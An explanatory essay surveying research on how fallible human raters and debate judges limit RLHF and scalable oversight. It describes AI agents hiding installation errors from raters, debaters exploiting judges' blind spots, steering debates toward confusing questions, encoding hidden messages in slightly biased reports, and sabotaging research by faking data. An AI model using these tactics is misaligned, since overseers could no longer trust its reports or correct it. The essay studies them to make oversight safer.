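Raters may want the right thing and reason well, yet not see what the system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an AI agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log is empty, the rater has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried the installation.

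Some invented numbers show what RLHF learns from this. Suppose an open failure costs the user 5 points and a hidden one costs 6, because the user also has to discover it. Not trying costs nothing. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure values the log at

0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2.

The hidden failure therefore earns a higher reward than the open one, although it is worse. This changes only if the rater thinks that a failure was hidden in more than 83% of the cases with an empty log.

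Suspicious raters can teach an agent to produce output that the user doesn't want. Suppose a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which produces a long log that the user would rather not have. If raters assume that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to turn on the logging.

Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation, because it makes raters overestimate the result. They call the second overjustification, because the agent gives up some real performance to stop raters from underestimating the result. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to raters is not actually the best, it involves at least one of the two. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and that raters follow the standard model except that they judge what they believe happened. Lang and colleagues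 consider this optimistic, since real raters have other faults.

A developer who knew what raters believe could correct for those beliefs. In four simulated cases, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the case that failed, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the agent had used the command for hiding errors. Comparing logs could not show how the rater would value installations with and without that command separately, so the reward remained uncertain even with a perfect theory of the rater.

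### Raters who want different things

The standard model can also go wrong when no rater makes a mistake. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity.

They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' preferences. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government grants for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users find this information a slight nuisance, worth −1 point, and that it is worth 20 points to the other 20%. On average it is worth

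0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points,

so the chatbot should include it. But each comparison records only which answer a user preferred, not how strongly. Leaving the grants out wins 80% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer ln(4) ≈ 1.4 points higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the alternatives. With more than two answers, this is not the same as a majority vote. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank a brief answer first, a detailed one second and a rambling one last. The other 40 rank them detailed, rambling, brief. The brief answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The detailed answer wins 40% against the brief one and 100% against the rambling one, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore ranks the detailed answer highest, although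 most raters prefer the brief one, which would come first if the rambling answer were left out.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair equally often. When hidden context acts like ordinary noise that affects every answer in the same way, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. They also note that Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences.

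"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proposes a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range warns of hidden context, such as which standard a rater was using. The paper tests the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of pair preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model that judged each answer by the bottom of its range preferred the harmful answer for 13%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The method reduced the harm from mixing two standards, but someone still had to decide that the model should be cautious when raters disagreed.

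### When can cross-checking repair a corrupted reward?

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats rater mistakes, software bugs and tampering as one problem, in which the reward that a system observes differs from the true reward. One of the paper's examples is a household robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because water short-circuits its sensor.

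If the reward could be corrupted in any way, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes. The proof resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal. For every true reward there is an opposite one that, with an opposite corruption, produces the same observations. A strategy that does well in one case does badly in the other, so every strategy's worst-case loss is at least half of the greatest possible loss.

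Cross-checking helps if corruption is limited. Suppose the system can learn about a situation's reward from other situations, for example by asking someone in the kitchen about the shower, and that at most q situations corrupt what it learns there. Everitt and colleagues prove that the system can find the true reward if, for each situation it needs to evaluate, it has either one source it knows to be safe or more than 2q sources. With q = 2, five sources are enough, because at least three are right and those three agree.

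The theorem suits a broken sensor that gives false readings about everything while the robot is in the shower. It suits biased raters less well, because their mistakes depend on what they are judging. In the worked example, 60 of every 100 raters make the same mistake about the same answer, so a majority vote would confirm the mistake. Everitt and colleagues say that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably call for different assumptions. A safe source, such as an expert whose answer the developer knows to be right, would still help.

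They also suggest having the system choose at random among many options with high observed rewards instead of taking the highest. If at most 0.1% of situations are corrupt, this limits the average loss to about 6% of the maximum reward. The bound assumes that good options are common and that the system can stay in any situation. It gives little protection if a whole style of answer, such as a confident one, gets too high a reward.

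### When do small errors stay small?

No theory of raters will be exactly right, so developers need to know how much a slightly wrong one matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when a system infers a reward by watching people perform a task, a tiny error in its model of the person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. But their example requires the person to behave strangely in exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

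They also proved a more hopeful result. If D measures how far the person's real behaviour differs from the assumed behaviour, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × D,

where k is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between possible rewards. A better model of the person therefore lowers the limit on the error. The result requires behaviour to respond steadily to the reward. If making chocolate more rewarding leads someone to choose vanilla less often, making it more rewarding still must not bring vanilla back into favour. It also assumes that the data point to a single reward, so it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann.

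Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before reaching the landing pad. A system that assumed near-perfect play made errors when inferring where they were trying to land. The error shrank as the researchers made the assumed play more realistic, and there was no sign that a small mistake in the model of the players ruined the result.

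Lang and colleagues proved a similar result for raters with a limited view. If a perfect model of what the raters believe would leave no uncertainty about the reward, small errors in that model cause only small errors in the learned reward.

The kind of error also matters. In tests with simulated people, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming people make the standard kind of random error did far more damage than the irrationality itself. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studied systems that are wrong about which options a person could choose from. If a shopper could not judge the cheaper of two packages and bought the other, a robot unaware of this may conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. Some of these mistakes did little harm, but the worst pushed the learned reward towards the opposite of the true one.

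Training can still amplify a small error in the reward, as it did in the worked example. A developer who knows the reward is slightly wrong can limit the damage with a stronger penalty, but the model will then also learn less from the correct judgments.

### Better models of raters

Some recent work tries to replace the standard model's single kind of rater. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each rater a competence c between −1 and 1 and change the formula to

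P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(c × (r(A) − r(B))).

A rater with competence c = 1 follows the standard model, one with c = 0 guesses, and one with c = −1 tends to choose the worse answer. The method estimates each rater's competence and the rewards together, without needing questions whose answers the developer already knows.

On two real datasets the gains were small. Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 79.2% when people judged which of two faces was older, and from 68.0% to 69.6% when they judged which of two passages was harder to read. The gains grew when the researchers added simulated spammers who clicked at random, always chose the same side, or deliberately gave wrong answers. These spammers made up as much as 44% of all raters.

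But the formula depends only on competence multiplied by the reward gap, so reversing the sign of every reward and every competence leaves its predictions unchanged, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. To pick between the two versions, someone has to assume that most raters are not choosing the worse answer. In the worked example that assumption would be wrong, and the method would tend to assign higher competence to the raters fooled by the confident answer than to those who got it right.

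Other methods from 2026 have the same weakness. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's pattern of errors from disagreements with other raters. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison instead of each rater, and explicitly relies on most comparisons being reliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to raters whose choices change with time, wording or the order of the answers. This would catch careless raters but miss a rater who always trusts a confident tone.

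Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, address systematic error more directly by modelling what raters think they saw. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but raters sometimes gave it credit for just moving in front of the ball. If the developer knew that those raters believed the hand had grasped the ball, their approval would be good evidence that they wanted it grasped. The system could then learn to grasp the ball instead of learning to look as if it had.

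Learning what raters value from their feedback requires a good account of their beliefs. Lang and Forré describe an outcome by its features, such as "the ball is in the hand", and assume that raters add up the value of the features they believe are present. Under this assumption, the feedback determines the value of every possible outcome if raters' beliefs vary enough to separate the features that matter. Nobody has a full list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large AI models, which may contain them. Lang and Forré did not test this proposal experimentally.

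Developers can already correct for a bias that they can name. FactorBT, an older method that Shejole and colleagues used for comparison, estimates how much irrelevant features, such as an answer's position on the screen, affect each rater. Position is easy to correct for because it has nothing to do with quality. Correcting for a confident tone is harder because an answer may be confident for good reason. Developers need some questions with known answers to find out how much of the raters' preference for confident answers is a mistake.

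## What happens to debate's guarantees when the judge makes mistakes?

If a judge favors confident answers, an opponent in a debate could correct for this by showing that a confident answer is wrong. But the original debate theorem assumes a judge who never makes mistakes, so it doesn't show how many mistakes an opponent can correct. Since 2024, theorists have worked out what debate can still guarantee under weaker assumptions about the judge.

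### A procedure that consults people

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives the example of a model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, and interpreting each one takes human judgment. In principle, a developer could ask legal experts about every passage and combine their answers according to fixed rules, but this would cost far too much for a single training example.

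Theorists call the experts a human oracle, written H. H's answer to a question may be partly random, because two lawyers can disagree and one lawyer can change their mind. M is the procedure that needs the experts to answer many questions, and M(H) is the result it would give with these experts. A good debate gives the same result as M(H) but needs people to answer only a few of the questions.

Suppose Alice argues that the answer is yes and Bob argues that it is no. If M(H) is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. If M(H) is no, an honest Bob keeps Alice's probability of winning at or below s, whatever she does. Here c is above one half and s is below it. If people always answer the same question the same way, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest side always wins.

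Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates with these properties in which the honest side needs little more computing power than it would take to solve the problem alone, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. When people's answers vary at random, the result also requires that small changes in the probability of each answer have only a limited effect on the outcome. They checked their main theorem for this case with the proof checker Lean.

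The competition between Alice and Bob is essential. Classical methods let a weak checker verify the work of one powerful but untrusted system, but they need an exact definition of the whole computation, and nobody has one for human judgment. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) cites proofs that no such method can efficiently verify every computation that consults an oracle. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that one would essentially have to "read the code" of human judgment to use the classical methods.

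These theorems compare the debate with M(H), and H can be wrong. If every expert misreads a clause in the same way, M(H) approves the contract, and the theorem guarantees that the debater defending it wins. This is partly reasonable for contracts, because a court's reading settles what a clause means, but a bridge may collapse whatever the engineers believe. A developer who wants true answers about bridges therefore also needs to show that M(H)'s answers are true.

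Newer protocols don't supply that argument. Li and colleagues improved the incentives so that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. But their protocol still ends with a person answering one last question, and Alice loses if her answer differs from that person's.

### A safety case that needs good human input

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute describe what the second argument would require. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They imagine an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, on tasks that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.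 The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

The safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because the company continues to train the agent through debates about its work.
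4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

The judge matters most for the second claim. Here M is a procedure that considers every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge decide each line of debate. Buhl and colleagues need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M and that those answers are mostly true. They expect a model that imitates people to do most of the judging. Mistakes can arise because people are wrong about the world or because the model is wrong about what people would say. The "good human input" assumption is that neither problem causes much systematic error.

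Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by the judge to average out over training, because honesty still wins most debates. But if a shared misconception makes judges pick the wrong side in 70% of debates about statistics, further training makes the agent more dishonest about statistics.

Random errors can still do harm when a lot depends on one verdict. For the final research paper, Buhl and colleagues propose holding several debates and using the paper only if it passes them all. If random errors lead judges to pass a false paper 20% of the time, it has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of passing five debates. If judges wrongly reject sound papers just as often, about two thirds of sound papers also fail. But if the false paper exploits a misconception that makes judges pass it 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance of passing all five.

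Systematic errors also undermine the fourth claim. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and needs at least ten bad ones to sabotage the research. With an error rate of 0.1%, it takes one bad action per run on average, and if its errors are independent, the chance of at least ten is roughly one in ten million. If the judges' misconceptions raise the error rate to 2%, the average rises to twenty, more than enough for sabotage. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the agent makes each remaining error as harmful as it can.

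One proposal is to run trial debates to find out how often people are wrong. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but someone who judges proofs well may judge research plans badly. Where nobody knows the answer, researchers can look for familiar biases, though they would miss unfamiliar ones. It is also unclear how low systematic error would need to be. The main worry about the model that imitates people is that it could deliberately misrepresent them, perhaps to help the agent it is judging. The model doesn't need to be smarter than people, so a developer could try to show that it is incapable of doing this.

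Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the most challenging parts of the case, and they concede that the whole argument is "not that strong with current techniques". They also make the problem easier by leaving out questions that involve value judgments and choosing a field, AI research, where they expect moral and emotional biases to matter less. That is sensible for a first attempt, but it means the argument doesn't extend to an agent that gives medical or political advice.

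### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

One of the remedies that Buhl and colleagues mention is to let debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate and co-wrote the safety case, worked out a version of this in 2025. He assumes that people are wrong about only a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. If x is a question drawn at random from a distribution μ, then

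P(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε.

Alice again tries to prove a statement and Bob tries to refute her. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a share ε of all questions, as measured by μ. Whenever one of these questions goes to a person during the debate, Bob can replace their answer with any answer he likes.

This protects the judge from false arguments that work only because people are mistaken. People are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, so Bob can include all their mistakes in his set and correct them without having to persuade anyone that they are biased. But he can also overrule correct answers, so Alice needs an argument that holds whichever answers he changes. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has such an argument.

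For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten. If Alice's argument is a chain of five steps that must all be right, Bob overrules one and wins. If she instead cites 30 experiments, and her conclusion holds as long as more than half of them were sound, Bob loses because he would have to overrule 15.

Other theorists also require arguments that survive a few wrong answers. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob wins immediately if he can show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose Alice says a statistical assumption is justified because most of 99 published papers support it. If she claims 66 do, Bob can check a few of them at random. If she claims only 50, a mistake about one paper would overturn her conclusion, so she loses.

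*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) shows that if a computation's result stays the same when a small share of the human answers change, one AI system can prove the result without an opponent. It calls this a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a result that depended on a few of their answers wouldn't mean much. That is a good reason to want robust results, but it doesn't show that the answers to the questions developers care about are robust. The paper suggests rephrasing questions or using the majority answer from several people, which would help with random errors but not with shared misconceptions. Buhl and colleagues need a similar property for their safety case and don't yet know how to support it with evidence.

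Requiring robustness also means rejecting some true claims. A long mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, so by this standard it is as fragile as possible. Alice would need several independent proofs, or some other way to compensate for a faulty step.

Random errors can also become a problem again. Li and colleagues may have to run their debate many times to catch a lie, and a single catch is enough to reject Alice's claim. If a person gets the last question wrong at random one time in 100, an honest Alice has a 63% chance of losing at least one of 100 debates. The theorem avoids this by treating human judgment as a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question. With real people, a developer would need others to confirm each catch.

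### Debaters choose the questions

A judge's error rate depends on which questions the judge is asked, and in a debate the debaters choose those questions. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally face. If trained debaters learn to draw half of their final questions from that 1%, the judge will be wrong at least half the time, even though people's error rate on ordinary questions is still 1%.

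In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win. They call urgently for solutions to this problem, known as judge hacking, and suggest diverse juries as one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used a weaker AI model as the judge, calls judge hacking the default outcome of training with current debate methods unless developers restrict the debaters. It also notes that convincing a judge of the correct solution seems considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots, which limits how much debate can achieve. A human judge might have fewer or different blind spots, but debaters would still gain by exploiting them.

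Bob's power to overrule answers doesn't solve the problem, whichever questions a developer uses to measure ε. Suppose the developer uses the questions people normally face. A debate about an obscure chemical reaction might involve only 500 questions, which make up a millionth of the total. Bob's 1% allowance covers all 500, so he can overrule every answer and make Alice lose even if she is right. One critic made this point with an imaginary oracle that knows which computer programs eventually stop. The answers relevant to any one program are a tiny share of all the oracle's answers, so Bob could change them all if he chose which answers to overrule after hearing the question.

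The developer could instead measure ε on the questions that trained debaters ask, which are easy to find by watching the debaters. Bob's allowance is then suitably small, but it is much less plausible that people are nearly always right, because the debaters may have chosen the questions to be confusing. If people are wrong about 20% of the questions and Bob can overrule 1%, most of the mistakes remain.

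Bob must also stick to one set of questions to overrule, or he could overrule whatever hurts him most as the debate unfolds. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. During the debate, Cliff says whether Bob may overrule a given question, and then returns to his original state. The judge can also test Cliff on random questions to check that he doesn't overrule too many. However, Cliff must already know what to do about questions that nobody has raised yet, which could be very hard. Irving doesn't know how to let Bob make these decisions gradually.

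Irving also answered the objection that nobody can measure ε on questions whose answers are unknown. He said developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as giving a team of experts more time, and compare these with ordinary answers. This also requires knowing μ, which he considers hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. He admits that this option "isn't amazing".

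Comparing people with experts would reveal carelessness and ignorance, but not mistakes that the experts share. Raising ε until progress stops shows how much error the task can tolerate, but doesn't measure the actual error rate. Still, if the system stops being useful when ε is above 0.5%, and trial debates show that people are wrong 5% of the time, the developer should not rely on this protocol.

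Wei Dai's worry about unfamiliar questions also applies to debate, where judges could face questions they have never considered. They might give confused answers or need a long time to think. He also argues that people accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Irving broadly agrees about the risk but hopes that debate can at least detect it. He compares people's understanding to Newtonian physics, which works well within certain limits. Physicists knew the speeds and sizes at which they had tested it before they knew what would replace it. Debaters could similarly argue that a question lies outside the range where human judgment is reliable, and the system would then decline to answer.

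Declining to answer is safer than guessing, but it makes the system less useful, and a competitor's system might answer anyway. Irving accepts this limit and hopes the world won't require perfect answers to such questions. Wei Dai is less hopeful, because people can see that a theory is wrong about some questions without being able to say exactly where it is right.

### The cost of a few misjudged debates

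Most theorems about debate assume that the debaters already know how the judge will respond, but in training they have to learn this. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak et al., 2026) studies how many wrong answers the debaters give while they learn. In each round, the debaters receive a question, propose an answer, argue for and against it, and hear the judge's verdict, but they never see the true answer.

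Let d be the number of wrong answers that the debaters can't avoid with a perfect judge, even if they use the best fixed strategy. Now suppose that the judge gets k rounds wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every constant d above 1, there are problems on which

wrong answers with a perfect judge = d,

wrong answers with k misjudged rounds ≥ C × d × k,

where C is a positive constant. Each misjudged round can therefore cost on the order of d wrong answers.

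In ordinary online learning, a learner guesses an answer and then sees the correct one. If k of these supposedly correct answers are false, the learner can keep its mistakes to about

k + O(√(kL) + L),

where L measures how hard the problem is. When k is large, the other terms matter little, so each false answer costs about one mistake. If 1% of the answers are false, the learner's error rate approaches 1%. With debate it can stay many times higher.

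An example from Lechner and colleagues shows where the extra mistakes come from. Suppose the same question comes up in every round. Either the answer is no, and no argument will make the judge say yes, or the answer is yes, and exactly one of 40 possible arguments will convince the judge. Each debate tests two arguments, so the debaters can test all 40 in 20 rounds. If they alternate between answering yes and no during those rounds, they give ten wrong answers and then know the truth.

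If the judge may wrongly say no in up to five debates, an argument that fails once might still be the right one, so the debaters have to test each argument six times. This takes 120 rounds and results in 60 wrong answers. Lechner and colleagues prove that a better strategy can reduce such a total only by a constant factor. In ordinary learning, the debaters would have seen the answer after each round, and five false answers would have made little difference.

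The judge's errors do so much damage here because they fall on the few verdicts the debaters could have learned from. If the judge instead missed the right argument at random one time in ten, testing it twice would leave only a 1% chance of missing it both times. So this example doesn't contradict Buhl and colleagues' view that random errors average out.

Errors that always favour the wrong answer can do damage even if they happen in random rounds. In another example, two debaters each choose between two arguments, and the judge gives the right verdict for three of the four possible combinations. If the debaters choose at random, the judge is right 75% of the time. They can then go with the majority of past verdicts and expect fewer than nine wrong answers, however many rounds they play. But if the judge also favours the wrong answer in a random third of rounds, the share of right verdicts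 falls to

2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.

The verdicts now contain no information about the answer, and the debaters are wrong half the time however long they continue.

Lechner and colleagues chose these problems to be difficult, and they don't estimate d for any real task. They also prove that on any problem with a finite d, cooperating debaters can keep the expected number of wrong answers to at most 16dk. Competition wouldn't prevent the many mistakes on the difficult problems, because the lower bound on mistakes applies however the debaters choose their arguments. Competition can even add mistakes when the judge is perfect. In one example, rivals who each try to minimise their own regret give wrong answers in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters give at most one.

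A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained on debates will be wrong only as often as its judges are. It would help to check whether judges make their mistakes in debates that settle an important point, because an average error rate doesn't show this.

### A right verdict and a wrong impression

A debater can also mislead a judge who reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance. The debater can choose evidence that proves the danger and also suggests neglect. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe, but may also blame a maintenance crew whose work the debate never examined.

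Holland and colleagues show how this could happen in one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols. Alice reports the probability of each step in a long computation, and Bob challenges her if a report is too far off. Alice can raise all her reports by a small amount, Δ, if a hidden claim is true and lower them by Δ if it is false. Bob can't successfully challenge such small changes one at a time. But someone who sees the whole debate can detect them, just as someone can detect a slightly weighted coin by tossing it many times.

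If the debate has T steps, the amount of information it reveals about the hidden claim grows at least in proportion to

Δ² × T,

until there is nothing left to reveal. As long as Δ is small enough, Alice's chance of winning hardly changes.

In the proof, "small enough" means less than 1/2,400. At that size, Δ² × T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps, far more than a person could read. The theorem therefore shows that a correct verdict doesn't prevent hidden messages, but not that people are likely to be misled this way. It also measures what someone could work out from the debate, which may be much more than a human judge would notice or believe. The bridge example is more worrying in practice because choosing evidence is an easy way to influence people, but the theorem doesn't measure how well choosing evidence works.

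As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a series of reports that are all biased in the same direction. Checking 100 steps together can reveal a bias about ten times smaller than checking one step can. In their theorem, an unbiased Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when she is right, while an Alice whose bias exceeds the new limit wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work, and smaller biases still go undetected. The check also wouldn't catch a debater who reports every probability accurately but selects which facts about the bridge to mention.

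| Assumption about the judge | Guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment defines the right answer (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | The honest side is likely to win, and always wins if people's answers never vary | A misconception that people share counts as correct |
| People make few systematic errors (Buhl and colleagues) | Few wrong answers in low-stakes use, if the other claims in the safety case also hold | Training teaches the agent to exploit shared misconceptions |
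| People are wrong about at most a share ε of questions (Irving, 2025) | False claims lose if debaters have unlimited computing power | True claims with fragile support lose too, and debaters may steer towards questions people get wrong |
| The judge makes systematic errors (Voudouris, Witte and Akata) | None for the honest side | Dishonest debaters can win |
| The judge gets k rounds wrong (Lechner and colleagues) | At most 16dk expected wrong answers if debaters cooperate | On some problems, wrong answers rise from d to the order of d × k |
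| The judge reaches the right verdict (Holland and colleagues) | The answer to the question is correct | Debaters can influence what the judge believes about other things |

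## Is it enough to trust people on small, easy questions?

The best reply to the evidence of human error is that scalable oversight does not need people to answer hard questions. If AI systems can split a hard question into easy ones, people only have to be reliable on the easy ones. Someone who can't judge a hundred-page report may still be able to say whether a number in the summary matches a number in a table. Most of the high error rates in earlier experiments came from people judging whole claims about subjects such as law or COVID-19, so those rates may be a poor guide to how well people answer such small questions.

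### How little a judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, give this reply a mathematical form by counting how many bits (zeros or ones) a judge has to read to decide a debate. They treat the problem as a computation made of gates, simple steps that each work out one bit from two others. Alice writes down the result of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of that gate, its result and its two inputs, and checks that single step. For a computation with s gates, this takes at most

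log₂(s) + 3 bits.

Naming one gate among a million takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits. For a computation with a billion billion gates, the judge would read 63.

The judge couldn't read much less than this. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, can reach only about a million different bits, so 20 is too few if the answer could depend on any of ten million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the amount the judge needs to read grows only logarithmically.

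The theorem limits how much a judge has to read, but it assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and the debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open how many more questions the judge would have to answer if the problem involved human values.

### One wrong answer among a thousand

Suppose that a question splits into 1,000 leaf questions and that people get each one wrong 1% of the time, independently. If every answer matters and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance that all of them are right is

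0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. Amplification would face these odds if the overseer simply combined the answers. But more people can solve this problem cheaply. If five people answer each leaf question and the majority decides, the chance that all 1,000 answers are right rises to 99%.

In debate, the debaters narrow their dispute to one leaf question and a person answers only that question, so random error stays near 1% however large the argument is.

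Neither method removes shared mistakes. If the 1% of errors fall on the same ten questions for everyone, asking five people is no better than asking one. In a debate, a liar needs only one of those ten questions to win, and may be able to steer the debate towards it.

People can easily get a short question wrong. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test for it gives the right result 95% of the time. If asked whether someone who tests positive probably has the disease, many people would say yes. The chance is only about 2%, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber sick people who do.

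### The cost of many small checks

Someone who uses an AI model alone has no opponent to point out the weak step, so they have to choose what to check. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out how many checks such a person needs. In their main example, an AI model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no clashes. The organiser picks requirements at random, such as that one speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and compares each with the original records. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

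Let q be the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the chance that they do carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every slip passes a false claim or fails a true one. If the AI model always supplies the information the person needs, then after n checks

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ,

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ cⁿ.

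For example, suppose that a correct check catches a false claim one time in four and that the person slips 2% of the time.

| Number of checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 24.5% | 9.6% |
| 11 | 4.5% | 19.9% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 33.2% |

It takes 11 checks to bring false acceptance below 5%, and by then the person may reject a true claim one time in five.

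These limits hold only if the person is reliable at every check, whatever the model has told them so far. Zhang and colleagues point out that being reliable on average is not enough, because a model could give accurate answers in a form that makes the person more likely to make mistakes. The condition also fails if the person has a blind spot, such as never noticing omissions.

Several small checks can still do better than one large one. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). They want a wrong product to pass at most 5% of the time. Redoing the whole multiplication would catch every error if done perfectly, but they assume the person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could pass 6.2% of the time. The alternative is a quick random test that catches a wrong product at least half the time. They assume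 the person does each test correctly about 99% of the time. After five tests, a wrong product passes at most 3.3% of the time and a right one passes at least 91% of the time.

This advantage depends on figures that Zhang and colleagues chose for illustration. If they had assumed half the mental load for the full multiplication, it would have met the target too. Splitting a task leaves the person less effort to spend on each check and more chances to make a mistake, so it helps only if the small checks are much easier.

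Small checks can also be too weak to be useful. If a schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements, checking one requirement at random will find the problem 1% of the time. An organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need to require more than 300 passed checks to reduce the chance of accepting the bad schedule to 5%. In the worst case, they would almost certainly reject a good schedule before it passed that many.

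Zhang and colleagues report simulations with AI models, not tests on people. In each simulation, one model, the checker, challenged another's answers to exam questions. On the harder of two sets of questions, one checker accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers and only 25% of the right ones, perhaps because it didn't know enough to check them. In another pair of models, the checker accepted 37% of the wrong answers and 74% of the right ones. These results don't test the theorems, because the checkers didn't follow the rules that the theorems require, but they suggest that asking for details helps little if the checker can't judge them.

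### Judging an argument one step at a time

William Saunders and colleagues at Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied how to divide up reasoning, tested whether people could judge an argument when each of them saw only one step. An expert read a film review and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, with subclaims and quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge estimated how likely their step was to hold, and the researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed.

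The experiment collected 2,722 judgments on arguments for 49 claims. Judges who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With the full arguments, which had about four steps each, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

Even this modest result is probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the passing mark after seeing the data. Their best setting in effect let the most sceptical judge of each step decide. Two other settings were right 59% and 55% of the time. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and on average they leaned towards believing claims the experts considered false. When judges saw the main claim and its quotations in a single step, the method was right 65% of the time, and Ought could not show that splitting the argument further made a difference.

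The method rejected most true claims, as expected when every step has to pass. If each of four steps passes 80% of the time, a true claim passes all four only 41% of the time.

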